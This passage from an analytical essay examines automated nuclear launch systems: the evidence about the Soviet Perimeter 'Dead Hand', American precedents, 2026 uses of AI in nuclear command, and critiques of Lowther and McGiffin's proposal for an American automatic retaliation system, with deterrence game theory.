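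The 1984 test is weaker evidence for Blair's reading than it looks. It showed that a command rocket could launch a distant missile without a local crew, but not that sensors could launch the command rocket without an officer's consent, since the General Staff started the exercise and no nuclear weapon went off. Podvig made a similar objection in a comment under his own *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006), saying that Blair had confused the remote launch of missiles with an automatic decision to retaliate.

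Former Soviet officials contradicted one another in interviews for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995). Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in December 1992 that a system then in place would launch every remaining missile without anyone needing to push a button. Asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, he replied that it was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

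Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues nine months later that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. He said that two senior officials approved the concept, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and it "was never realized". According to Surikov, Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, who had told the interviewers that the system existed. A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviet Union had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several others thought the automatic trigger had entered service for use in crises.

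*Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) summarises an interview with Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, who described two ways to fire the command rockets. Leaders could fire them directly when they detected an attack and had no time for normal procedures, or they could lift a block and leave the decision to sensors. Kataev's account at least explains how honest witnesses could disagree, because years later they could easily confuse a working command rocket that had a manual trigger with a design for an automatic one.

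The best evidence that Perimeter was not fully automatic is a document from 1985. In it Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He was in a position to know what the Soviet Union had built, and he wrote this after the 1984 test. The proposal would have been unnecessary if Perimeter had already been fully automatic. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated fully automatically.

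Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command, also supports the view that Perimeter kept humans in the launch decision. *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, a History News Network extract from Thompson's article, quotes him as saying that Perimeter removed "unique responsibility from high politicians and the military". However, Thompson and Podvig both relied on Yarynich, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

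The most authoritative later Russian statement came in 2011 from Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces. He told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was on duty and that its rockets could carry the launch order when commanders could not reach some launchers any other way. He described it as a means of communication and did not claim that it could decide to retaliate.

The evidence therefore best supports the view that leaders must switch Perimeter on and that officers in a bunker then give the order. On that view, Perimeter is closest to level 2 on the scale of automation, because instruments report that the conditions are met and a person acts on the report. The automatic design would have been level 4 once leaders activated it. The evidence is weakest on how freely the officers could refuse. Podvig says their autonomy is unknown, and a crew ordered to launch whenever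 three conditions are met might behave much like Blair's automatic machine.

### Time to wait, and a secret deterrent

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made nuclear war by mistake less likely. If satellites reported an attack that might not be real, Soviet leaders who feared losing the power to retaliate might launch on warning. Perimeter let them send the preliminary command and wait instead. Retaliation would follow a real attack even if the leaders were dead, but in a false alarm no warheads would explode, so the reserve post would have no grounds to launch.

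Thompson's sources described this as the system's main purpose. One of them, Zheleznyakov, said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" on the Soviet side, in a passage of the article reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Podvig adds that the threshold for sending the preliminary command was not especially high because it was not a launch order. Leaders could respond to a doubtful warning without committing themselves to war.

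The Soviet Union would still have lost most of its land-based weapons by waiting. Podvig cites one Soviet document in which only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers were assumed to survive an attack, though these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said that Perimeter still worked but that Russia would have few missiles left by the time it was needed.

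It is also unclear how far Soviet leaders relied on this option. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that his main aim had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. Satellites would detect missiles about 30 minutes before impact, radar would confirm them at about 14 minutes, and an order would take 13 seconds to reach every launch site. He reckoned leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide and still fire in time. Podvig thinks that Soviet procedures normally called for waiting until explosions were confirmed, and that launching on warning alone would have been extremely risky. Surikov said the basic posture was to strike first in a crisis, because informed leaders did not trust Soviet systems to survive an attack. If he was right, Perimeter had not given those leaders the confidence it was meant to provide.

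It is odd to hide a deterrent from the enemy it is meant to deter. Ellsberg's critical risk, the threshold at which a country would strike first, shows the disadvantage of secrecy. If Washington had known that retaliation would survive the death of the Soviet leadership, striking first would have looked less attractive, and the American critical risk might have risen from 0.33 to 0.83, as in the earlier example of missiles made harder to destroy. Because of the secrecy, the American figure stayed at 0.33 and only the Soviet one could change. If assured revenge made suffering a first strike look slightly less terrible to Moscow, at −0.25 instead of −0.5, the Soviet figure would have risen to 0.4.

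In an extract in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson gives three reasons why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret: they were secretive about everything, they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it, and they had built it partly to deter themselves. The third reason fits the reading of Perimeter in which humans make the launch decision, because a backup that lets its owners wait is useful to them even if nobody else knows about it.

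The Soviet officials who wanted an automatic system understood that the adversary should know about it. Belyakov's proposal included "a notification to the adversary", which, according to Podvig, would have told the United States when the automatic mode was switched on during a period of threat. The secrecy around Perimeter is therefore weak evidence that it was not the system Belyakov proposed.

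### American precedents

The United States automated parts of nuclear defence earlier than the Soviet Union. SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was a network of computer centres that the US Air Force ran from the late 1950s to the early 1980s to defend North America against bombers. Its computers merged reports from many radars into one picture and calculated where fighters could intercept a target. They could also send steering instructions directly to aircraft and to Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles, some of which carried nuclear warheads. Officers still judged which aircraft were hostile and chose the weapons to send against them. SAGE therefore combined level 1 with some of level 2, and automated much of what happened after a person had decided.

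Attack assessment followed the same pattern once missiles became the main threat. Computers used data from radars, and later from satellites, to calculate how many missiles were coming, where they had been launched and where they would land. Officers then judged the results, as they still do, which makes this level 1, but dangerous false alarms still occurred.

The closest American equivalent to Perimeter's rockets was the Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from the 1960s until 1991. Its missiles carried radio transmitters that could broadcast a recorded launch order from space if other links had failed. Crews who received the order had to check it and fire their weapons themselves, whereas Perimeter's rockets could signal directly to the missiles. If the underground crews were dead, American officers in aircraft could launch land-based missiles by radio, but the officers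 had to turn keys to do so.

The United States also had sensors that could detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. It therefore had most of the parts of a dead hand but did not put them together. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Lovegood, 2009) gives Thompson's explanation that the United States feared accidents.

The United States dealt with the risk of decapitation mainly by giving launch authority to more people. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had permission to order retaliation if there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil and they had lost contact with national leaders, conditions much like Perimeter's. He called this an American "version of the doomsday machine" with less technical gadgetry. The Soviet problem therefore had a solution that didn't require sensors or command rockets.

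### What is automated in 2026

The table places the known and suspected uses on the four-level scale. "Documented" means officials or detailed technical sources describe the use, though they may not explain how it works.

| Country | Use | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sorting and combining missile-warning data | 1 | Documented |
| United States | AI in the cybersecurity of NC3 | Outside the scale | Documented, with few details |
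| United States | AI to predict an enemy launch | 1 | Inferred from contracts, documents and officials' remarks |
| Russia | Perimeter with a duty crew | Nearest to 2 | System documented, crew's freedom inferred |
| Russia | Perimeter launching by itself | 4 | Claimed, but the best evidence is against it |
| China | Satellite and radar warning for a rapid counterstrike | 1 | Documented, mainly by the Pentagon |
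| China | AI advice on a nuclear launch | 2 | No public evidence |

American commanders want more AI in the system but reject letting it make launch decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could inform commanders faster, but that a human decision must always remain in the loop. His statement permits levels 1 and 2 and, if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, rules out levels 3 and 4.

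Automation has progressed more slowly than the public debate might suggest. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3, but the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran.

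In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams wrote in September 2026 that AI was already moving into intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. Her examples come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so the nuclear part of her claim is partly an inference. The inference is reasonable because the same analysts and satellites often serve both conventional and nuclear war. An AI tool that helps an intelligence officer judge what Russia intends could shape a nuclear decision without being part of the launch system.

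Daniel Boguslaw argues in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* that AI is entering the systems that predict missile launches and pick targets for "left of launch" operations. These operations use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop missiles before they take off. He draws on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements. Such a tool could remain at level 1 and still be dangerous. A false prediction might lead the United States to attack another country's nuclear forces before that country had done anything, and a rival that knew of the tool would have more reason to fear a first strike.

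No public evidence shows that Russia has added modern AI to Perimeter, the system also known as the Dead Hand. In July 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he was moving two submarines. The remark shows that Russian politicians find the system's reputation useful, but not how the system now works. Podvig thinks today's procedures may differ in some respects from the Soviet ones. He expects the basic operations to be the same because the reasons for them have not changed, even though Russian doctrine now mentions launching on warning.

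China's forces are changing faster. The country's early-warning counterstrike posture, a form of launch on warning, depends on detecting an attack quickly. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. That would leave about 26 minutes to confirm the attack, decide and launch if the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, or about 11 minutes if it is fired from a submarine and takes 15.

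The Pentagon also reported that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training site in December 2024, as a rapid counterstrike would require. Kristensen and colleagues believe that China stores nearly all its warheads away from the launchers, so it probably could not launch much of its force this way without first mounting warheads on the missiles in its silos and keeping them there.

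A faster posture puts pressure on the people in the chain of command but does not automate their decisions. Chinese military writers have discussed "intelligentised" warfare for years, and the Pentagon describes Chinese plans to use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American forces. These plans mostly concern conventional war. They do not show that China is automating nuclear launch, and China's history gives some reason to doubt it, since its leaders long accepted more vulnerable missiles in return for strict political control. In November 2024 China also agreed publicly with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Pressure to automate is more likely to appear first in the warning system, where a command with few satellites and only minutes to act would have good reason to let software decide which signals to bring to Xi Jinping.

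## Does a weaker deterrent justify an automatic launch system?

An automatic launch system would address only a few of the ways American retaliation could fail. It could give a launch order if the president was dead, cut off or too slow, but it could not add warheads, hide launchers or get missiles through an enemy's defences. Lowther and McGiffin, the most prominent American advocates of a dead hand, now base their case on a broad decline in American deterrence, most of which automation cannot fix.

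### How the argument changed

Lowther and McGiffin's main premise in 2019 was attack-time compression, the shrinking time the United States has to respond to an attack. They listed four ways to deal with it: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence indicates a coming attack, putting adversaries under the same time pressure, and a command system based on artificial intelligence. They said the shrinking time concerned them more than the choice of remedy, and they conceded that AI was "no panacea".

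Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, traced the worry to courses on nuclear command that he and McGiffin had designed for the Air Force. The work left them doubting that a president could assess an attack, choose a response and send the order before the command system failed, along with the smaller backup network meant to survive an attack. This version of the argument is stronger because it depends less on how fast missiles fly.

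Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, added that China was rapidly expanding its arsenal, that Russia had invaded Ukraine and suspended New START, and that North Korea was building more weapons while the United States had added none. They concluded that the relative decline of the American arsenal made a dead hand "a necessity", whereas in 2019 it had been one option among four.

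At full strength, the argument has six premises:

1. An enemy will refrain from a first strike only if it expects retaliation.
2. Growing rival arsenals, new weapons and the collapse of arms control make American retaliation look less certain.
3. An attack could kill the president or break the command system before anyone gives a launch order.
4. The current modernisation programme will not remove this danger.
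5. A system that carries out the president's own earlier choices would remove it, without an unacceptable risk of launching by mistake.
6. No safer measure would work as well.

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that an enemy must expect retaliation. The other premises are disputed, and the conclusion needs all of them.

### The 2024 design

Lowther and McGiffin describe a system that would work in five steps.

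1. **Review.** After the election, in peacetime, the president and advisers go through a comprehensive set of first-strike scenarios. The president chooses a response to each.
2. **Programming.** Staff enter these choices into the command system.
3. **Detection.** Algorithms examine the sensor data, for example to judge whether a heat signature comes from a long-range missile. Several algorithms of different designs perform each task, and the result moves forward only if they all agree. If they disagree, a person has to step in.
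4. **Matching.** The system compares the attack with the scenarios and finds the closest response the president has chosen.
5. **Response.** In manual mode the system shows this response to the president, who decides. In automatic mode it authorises the response itself.

In a crisis, the president could switch the launch system from manual to automatic and tell the adversary so. The rule that algorithms must agree follows the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which every layer has holes but the holes rarely line up.

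Lowther and McGiffin oppose giving control to a general AI, one that could reason about almost any subject. They model their system on a Naval Postgraduate School design for uncrewed vessels, in which AI interprets sensor data and the main decisions follow plans made in advance. They therefore say their system would not give AI the authority to decide.

A system that follows fixed rules could not invent a response that the president had never considered. But fixed rules do not put a person in charge of the launch, and a system that follows them can start a nuclear war as surely as a general AI could. Manual mode is level 2 on the scale of automation because the president can reject the system's advice, while automatic mode is level 4.

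### One attack in both modes

Suppose that during a crisis a submarine fires eight missiles at Washington and two bomber bases, and the missiles will take 15 minutes to arrive. The president decided in peacetime to answer a small attack like this by firing 50 warheads at the attacker's military bases. Assume that the new software finishes assessing the attack at minute 2, rather than by minute 4 as in Blair's timeline, and that every human step takes as long as Blair estimates.

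| Minutes after launch | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 2 | Algorithms agree that an attack is under way | Algorithms agree, and the system authorises the 50-warhead response |
| 2–7 | Officers call the president and advisers into a conference | The order goes out, crews check it and the first missiles leave |
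| 7–8 | Officers brief the president, and the system shows the 50-warhead response | More missiles leave |
| 8–12 | President deliberates | The last land-based missiles leave by about minute 11 |
| 12–15 | President gives the order and the Pentagon sends it | No further decision |
| 15 | Warheads land | Warheads land |

Manual mode gives the president four minutes to deliberate instead of two. The president can accept the suggested response, choose another or wait. If nobody can reach the president, no order goes out until a successor takes over.

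In automatic mode, American missiles begin launching at about minute 6, whether or not the president has heard of the attack. Lowther and McGiffin describe no delay during which someone could object. If the eight missiles were a sensor error, the president in manual mode would have until minute 12 to find out. In automatic mode, the American missiles would already be in flight by then. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice*, a study of AI in nuclear command, that nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch.

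The automatic timetable leaves out radar confirmation. Lowther and McGiffin praise the American practice of checking satellite warnings against ground radar, and they want any new system to keep such safeguards. In Blair's timeline, radar confirms a land-based attack between minutes 10 and 15. An automatic system that waited for this confirmation and then took two minutes to send the order would send it by minutes 12 to 17. Blair's human process sends it by minute 20, so automation would save three to eight minutes. A system that did not wait would be much faster, but it would act on satellite data alone, even if many algorithms produced the same result from that data.

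### Do rival arsenals dwarf those of the democracies?

Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the combined arsenals of Russia, China and North Korea dwarf "the arsenal of democracy" in strategic and shorter-range weapons. Readers can check this claim against the 2026 estimates for the three largest arsenals and the Federation of American Scientists' October 2025 figures for the others. Those figures, as reproduced by Adda247, are 50 warheads for North Korea, 290 for France and 225 for Britain.

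| Warheads in military stockpiles | Russia, China and North Korea | United States, Britain and France |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,070 | 4,215 |
| Shorter-range weapons | about 1,890 | 200 |
| All others | about 3,180 | about 4,015 |

The table counts all British, French and North Korean warheads under "all others" because the estimates give no separate figure for their shorter-range weapons. By these estimates, the three authoritarian states have about 20 per cent more warheads in total, with more than nine times as many shorter-range weapons but fewer of all other types. China's growing arsenal will change the balance only slowly. Even with more than 1,000 warheads in 2030, China would have about a quarter of the present American stockpile, according to SIPRI estimates reported by defence-industry.eu.

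So "dwarfs" is accurate only for shorter-range weapons. Lowther and McGiffin's claim that Russia and China have more ways to raise or lower the intensity of a nuclear war is better supported. But a faster launch order would not give the United States the smaller weapons it lacks. Requiring an automatic response to every attack could even reduce a president's choices in a limited war.

### What automation could repair

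The table sets each way in which retaliation might be weakening against what an automatic system could do about it.

| Source of weakness | What automation could change |
|---|---|
| More Russian and Chinese warheads | Nothing, since it adds no American warheads |
| No treaty limits or inspections | Nothing, since it restores neither |
| Sensors that find submarines or mobile launchers | Nothing, since it cannot hide them |
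| Missile defences | Nothing, since the same share of warheads gets through |
| Accurate missiles aimed at silos | It could launch the silo missiles before impact |
| Less time to decide | It could select a response within seconds |
| Leaders dead or cut off | It could give the order in their place |
| Broken links to the forces | Little, unless the order goes out before the links fail |
| Attacks on warning sensors | Nothing, since it depends on those sensors |

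In the retaliation formula, automation mainly affects the share of warheads that receive a launch order. That share depends on whether anyone gives an order and on how many of the surviving forces it reaches. Automation could make it much more likely that an order is given. In the earlier worked example, about 518 American warheads would arrive after a surprise attack. If there were also a 20 per cent chance that nobody survived to give an order, the attacker would have a 20 per cent chance of facing no retaliation. A reliable automatic system might cut that chance to 1 per cent.

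That would be a real gain and is the best reason to consider such a system. But it is smaller than the change in the odds suggests, because a four-in-five chance of facing 518 warheads would already deter almost any government. The benefit for silos is even smaller, because the president would also have time to launch the silo-based missiles in an ordinary attack by land-based missiles.

An automatic launch order would still have to reach the forces. Its advantage is that it could be sent while the peacetime communications network was still working, but only if it went out before any warhead landed. Automatic mode is therefore a form of launch on warning. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) saw this as a difference from the Soviet Perimeter system, which checked for nuclear explosions. Perimeter's defenders valued it because it let leaders wait out a doubtful warning. Lowther and McGiffin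 say an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose, but theirs would respond to weapons still in flight. If it waited for explosions, it would be much less likely to respond to a false alarm, but the United States would lose its silos and perhaps the network.

Evidence that the command system is in poor condition does not by itself justify automating it. Lowther cites a study in which David Deptula, William LaPlante and Robert Haddick found that the system had suffered from neglect and argued that the United States could not guarantee deterrence without modernising it on a large scale. Better radios, aircraft and command posts would meet that need while leaving the launch decision with a person.

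### O'Brien's reply

The weapons analyst and historian Luke O'Brien answered the original proposal within a month in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), arguing that Russia's new weapons had not changed the strategic balance. The Avangard glider takes longer than an ordinary missile on a long flight, so leaders would have more warning. The Poseidon underwater drone could threaten ports, but it could not reach Strategic Command in Nebraska and would struggle to get near Washington. Cruise missiles fired from submarines had endangered the capital since the Cold War. He thought the new weapons were meant to get past American missile defences.

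Tracy and Wright's later simulations support O'Brien's broader point that gliders add little time pressure. He is less convincing about cruise missiles, because a long-standing danger may still be unsolved.

O'Brien's more damaging objection is that the system's data would be unreliable. An enemy preparing for war would feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the satellites and networks that supply other data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer's mastery of the board game Go, but O'Brien pointed out that a Go player always knows where the pieces are. A system sensitive enough to respond to patchy data might also respond to a fault. If it were designed to ignore such data, it might do no better than the people it replaced.

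Lowther's later writing strengthens this objection. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, which he wrote for War on the Rocks in 2023 with the Air Force officer Derek Williams, predicts that any attack would begin with attempts to disable the warning satellites and with cyberattacks and sabotage against the command system. In the 2024 design, a person must decide when the algorithms disagree. An attack that confused the sensors would therefore return the decision to people when they were most likely to be dead or out of contact. The designers could avoid this by treating lost data as a sign of attack, but then an ordinary breakdown might start a war.

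O'Brien wanted AI in nuclear warning as an aid to decisions, which puts him closer to manual mode than his paper's title suggests. In 1962 the CIA photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the pictures only in January 1963, after the crisis had ended. With software that made such connections quickly, American leaders, who were planning to invade, could have learned that nuclear warheads might already be on the island.

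He also argued that a computer cannot be held accountable for mass killing. This objection applies less to the 2024 design, because a president who had chosen the responses would be accountable for them. But nobody would have judged whether the attack was real.

### Lowther's answer and later critics

Lowther complained that critics had attacked a straw man, because AI was only one of four options. His complaint is partly fair, but Field had already judged that the two clearly preferred the AI option, and the 2024 article left little doubt that they did. Lowther also objected that sceptics expected perfection from machines but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and follow the group. He wrote that nuclear safety had come from layers of protection and that AI would need the same. He expected the usual order of "detect, decide, direct" to become "decide, detect, direct", with the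 decision made before any attack.

He was right that AI would improve quickly. CSIS's 2019 critique, *Bad Idea*, accepted that Lowther and McGiffin might have diagnosed the problem correctly but rejected their remedy, partly because of errors that self-driving cars and facial recognition software were making at the time. That evidence is now dated. CSIS also asked how confident a system should be before it launches, whether 95 per cent, 99 per cent or more. That question is as relevant now as it was then, and Lowther and McGiffin give no figure.

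Human error is a reasonable standard of comparison, but the record of layered safety supports automatic mode less than Lowther thinks. He and Williams note that whenever one layer of the American system failed, another caught the error, but some of those layers were people. A person also served as a layer in the Soviet system in 1983, when an officer dismissed a satellite report of five American missiles. Automatic mode would remove the last human layer, leaving several layers of software.

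Other critics focused on training data. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in comments to Field, pointed out that no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to rely on simulations. Lowther and McGiffin replied in 2024 that existing sensors had collected plenty of data for training algorithms on narrow tasks. Their reply is good for the task of recognising a missile launch but poor for deciding whether the launch is an attack, which also depends on politics and intentions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that AI has become far more capable but has proved very hard to protect from opponents who manipulate its inputs.

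The proposal has had little official support. Klare reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and strongly favoured military AI, answered the claim that America needed a dead hand with "No. We do not." Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a reprint of a 2025 Politico article, reports that the idea was being discussed, though "only by a minority".

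Hays rates a launch by AI without human authorisation or veto as high risk. He gives the same rating to AI advice that leaders treat as authoritative under time pressure, which is the main danger of manual mode. Slovic and Lin (2026) likewise warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information. But Hays also thinks AI could make warning data clearer, giving leaders longer to confer. Manual mode would help only if they used the extra minutes to check the warning instead of simply approving the suggested response sooner.

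The premise that no safer measure would work as well is the weakest of the six. Horowitz told Field that a country with a secure second strike can cope with changes in the speed of attack because it can still retaliate later. Schwartz and Horowitz also prefer a stronger second strike to automation. Even Lowther and Williams agreed in 2023 that it is "far sounder" to build forces that can survive a first strike, so that leaders need not decide on incomplete information. They proposed mobile missiles, more buried facilities and bombers on alert at scattered bases. They doubted that the United States was on course to build such a force, but their doubt is a reason to change the programme before automating the launch.

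### Responses chosen in advance

Lowther and McGiffin are right that presidents are badly prepared to make a launch decision. By their account, presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would first face the decision during a real attack. Thinking through scenarios calmly beforehand would probably improve the decision, but that does not require automation. A president could review the same scenarios and then decide in person when an attack came.

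The number of scenarios grows quickly. Suppose planners consider four possible attackers, three sizes of attack, four kinds of target, whether a conventional war is already under way, and whether the warheads are known to be nuclear. That makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 192 combinations. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take the president 32 hours, and the list still omits attacks on allies, accidental launches and offers of a ceasefire.

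Automatic mode would handle an unforeseen attack by choosing the closest prepared scenario, but programmers would have to define "closest". In the example above, suppose the president had prepared one response to a Russian submarine attack and another to a Chinese one, and the sensors could not show whose submarine had fired. Both scenarios would match equally well, so the system would have to pick a country or ask a person. A wrong choice would mean a nuclear attack on a country that had not fired. Klare describes a similar problem with new missiles that might carry either conventional or nuclear warheads and may arrive within five minutes. A president might well want to wait for the explosion before responding to one.

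The president's choices could also be out of date. A response chosen soon after an election might be three years old when the system used it, and the adversary might have a new leader or have begun peace talks. Regular reviews would reduce this problem, but they could not account for events that happened after the latest review.

A president may not agree to choose responses in advance for a machine to carry out. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that launching nuclear weapons is the last power national leaders would hand to a computer, though it allows that Perimeter may be a counterexample. Lowther and McGiffin admit that the idea may seem implausible, but say nobody can know until a president has tried it.

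### Switching to automatic in a crisis

Lowther and McGiffin expect switching to automatic launch to encourage restraint, because the adversary would know that any strike would bring a response. This could work when the chance of an American attack is below Ellsberg's critical risk, the level above which the adversary would strike first. If automatic retaliation discouraged the adversary as much as the hard-to-destroy missiles in the earlier example, it would raise the critical risk from 0.33 to 0.83.

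The switch would also make the adversary more afraid of an American attack, because the automatic system might launch by mistake. Suppose the adversary's estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If it believes that it cannot escape retaliation, it waits, because 0.4 is well below the new threshold of 0.83. But if it believes that the system is running and that it could disable it with a cyberattack or by destroying satellites, its threshold stays at 0.33. Its estimate now exceeds that threshold, which gives it a reason to strike that it did not have before the switch. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that announcing automatic mode could make an adversary more or less likely to strike, depending on whether it believes it can disable the system.

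In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns that even the perception that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. He is most worried about automated launch combined with AI that tracks an opponent's mobile missiles and submarines, since an opponent that expected to lose its forces would have more reason to use them early. An adversary might also respond by automating its own launch decisions. Klare describes the possible result as a "flash war", in which each side's computers classify the other's precautions as preparations for an attack and prepare to retaliate.

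Switching between manual and automatic mode creates further dangers. An adversary that expected the president to turn on automatic mode within hours might see those hours as its last chance to attack without certain retaliation. Once automatic mode was on, the adversary would have to avoid missile tests, satellite launches and conventional strikes that the American system might mistake for a nuclear attack, without knowing exactly what would trigger it. Returning to manual could also be difficult, because a president who had called automatic mode essential to deterrence would be giving it up while the adversary's forces might still be on alert.

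## Would other states believe an automatic threat?

Lowther and McGiffin expect an adversary to hold back once a president announces that automatic mode is on, but that depends on the adversary believing the announcement. Strategists have long argued that an automatic threat could be easier to believe than one a person has to carry out, because a person can always change their mind.

### Why retaliate at all?

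Suppose Russia destroys most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack but spares the cities. The president could still retaliate with submarines, but that would not undo the damage, and Russia would probably destroy the cities in reply. The RAND strategist Herman Kahn wrote that "the nation does not destroy itself in cold blood" (collected in Wohlstetter 2010, *Herman Kahn*). He thought that a president whose anger had cooled might prefer making the best of a bad situation to taking revenge. An attacker who expected this might not fear retaliation, however many submarines survived.

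In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but some French people doubted that American missiles would defend France. He treated the national border as a rough dividing line between threats to defend the homeland, which are usually credible without being stated, and other threats, which a government has to work to make believable.

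Lowther and McGiffin most want to strengthen the threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States. If Schelling is right, automation adds less to that threat than to any other. Their better argument is that the president might be dead or cut off, which is more about whether the United States could retaliate than whether it would choose to.

### Giving up the choice

Schelling argued that a government could make a doubtful threat believable by giving up the option of backing down. An army with a bridge behind it may retreat if the enemy keeps advancing, and the enemy knows this. If the army burns the bridge, it can only fight, so the enemy has to decide whether a battle is worth it. Schelling used the legal term "last clear chance" for the final opportunity to avoid a collision. A government that commits itself first leaves that chance to its opponent, who then has to give way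 if the collision is to be avoided.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up something to forfeit, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. An automatic launch system is an extreme case of the first.

Leaders have sometimes claimed they were bound to respond when they were not. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman against sending tanks to hold Berlin, saying "Our rockets will fly automatically." In October 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Americas with a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union. Schelling thought such threats could impress an opponent, but he did not want American deterrence to depend on them. He thought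 the Soviets would expect the Americans to think it over and find a way to give them "one more chance". Some French commentators proposed a legal arrangement that would put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control.

From the start, opponents of a hard line towards Moscow found the idea bizarre or dangerous, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. They thought it would reduce US flexibility and corner the Soviet Union.

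### A game with one choice removed

A small game tree shows what automation changes. An attacker is considering a strike that would destroy most of a defender's missiles but spare its cities. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

- **Attacker holds back:** attacker 0, defender 0
- **Attacker strikes:**
  - **Defender does not retaliate:** attacker 10, defender −50
  - **Defender retaliates and both lose their cities:** attacker −100, defender −100

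Solving the game starts with the last decision. After a strike, the defender prefers a payoff of −50 to one of −100, so it does not retaliate. The attacker foresees this and strikes, since 10 is better than 0.

Now suppose the defender has already turned on an automatic system that nobody can stop, so any attack leads to retaliation. The attacker gets −100 if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't, so it holds back, and the defender gets 0 instead of −50. The defender does better by giving up the option not to retaliate, even though it would want that option if an attack came.

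This works only if the attacker knows about the system. An attacker who doesn't know will strike, the system will retaliate, and the defender will end up with −100, worse than if it had built nothing. In an extract on WTTW's website, Ellsberg recalls that in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine before telling anyone, and a bomb from a single rogue American aircraft sets it off. Perimeter was also secret, which made it less useful for deterring Washington.

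However, the attacker can be deterred without being certain of retaliation. If *q* is the probability it assigns to retaliation, a strike is worth (1 − *q*) × 10 + *q* × (−100), or 10 − 110*q*. Striking is better than holding back only when *q* is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If the attacker stood to gain 50 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to one in three.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called this kind of threat one "that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountaineers roped together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, making it more likely that both will fall. Kahn likewise thought that a small risk of utter destruction might deter a country better than the certainty of lesser damage.

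A low threshold strengthens the case for automation, because even a doubtful claim to have such a system might deter. But it also makes the system less necessary. Even without one, an attacker would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that a president who had just suffered a nuclear attack would stay calm and do nothing. As Schelling noted, even a responsible government finds it hard to guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance.

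### Kahn's doomsday machine

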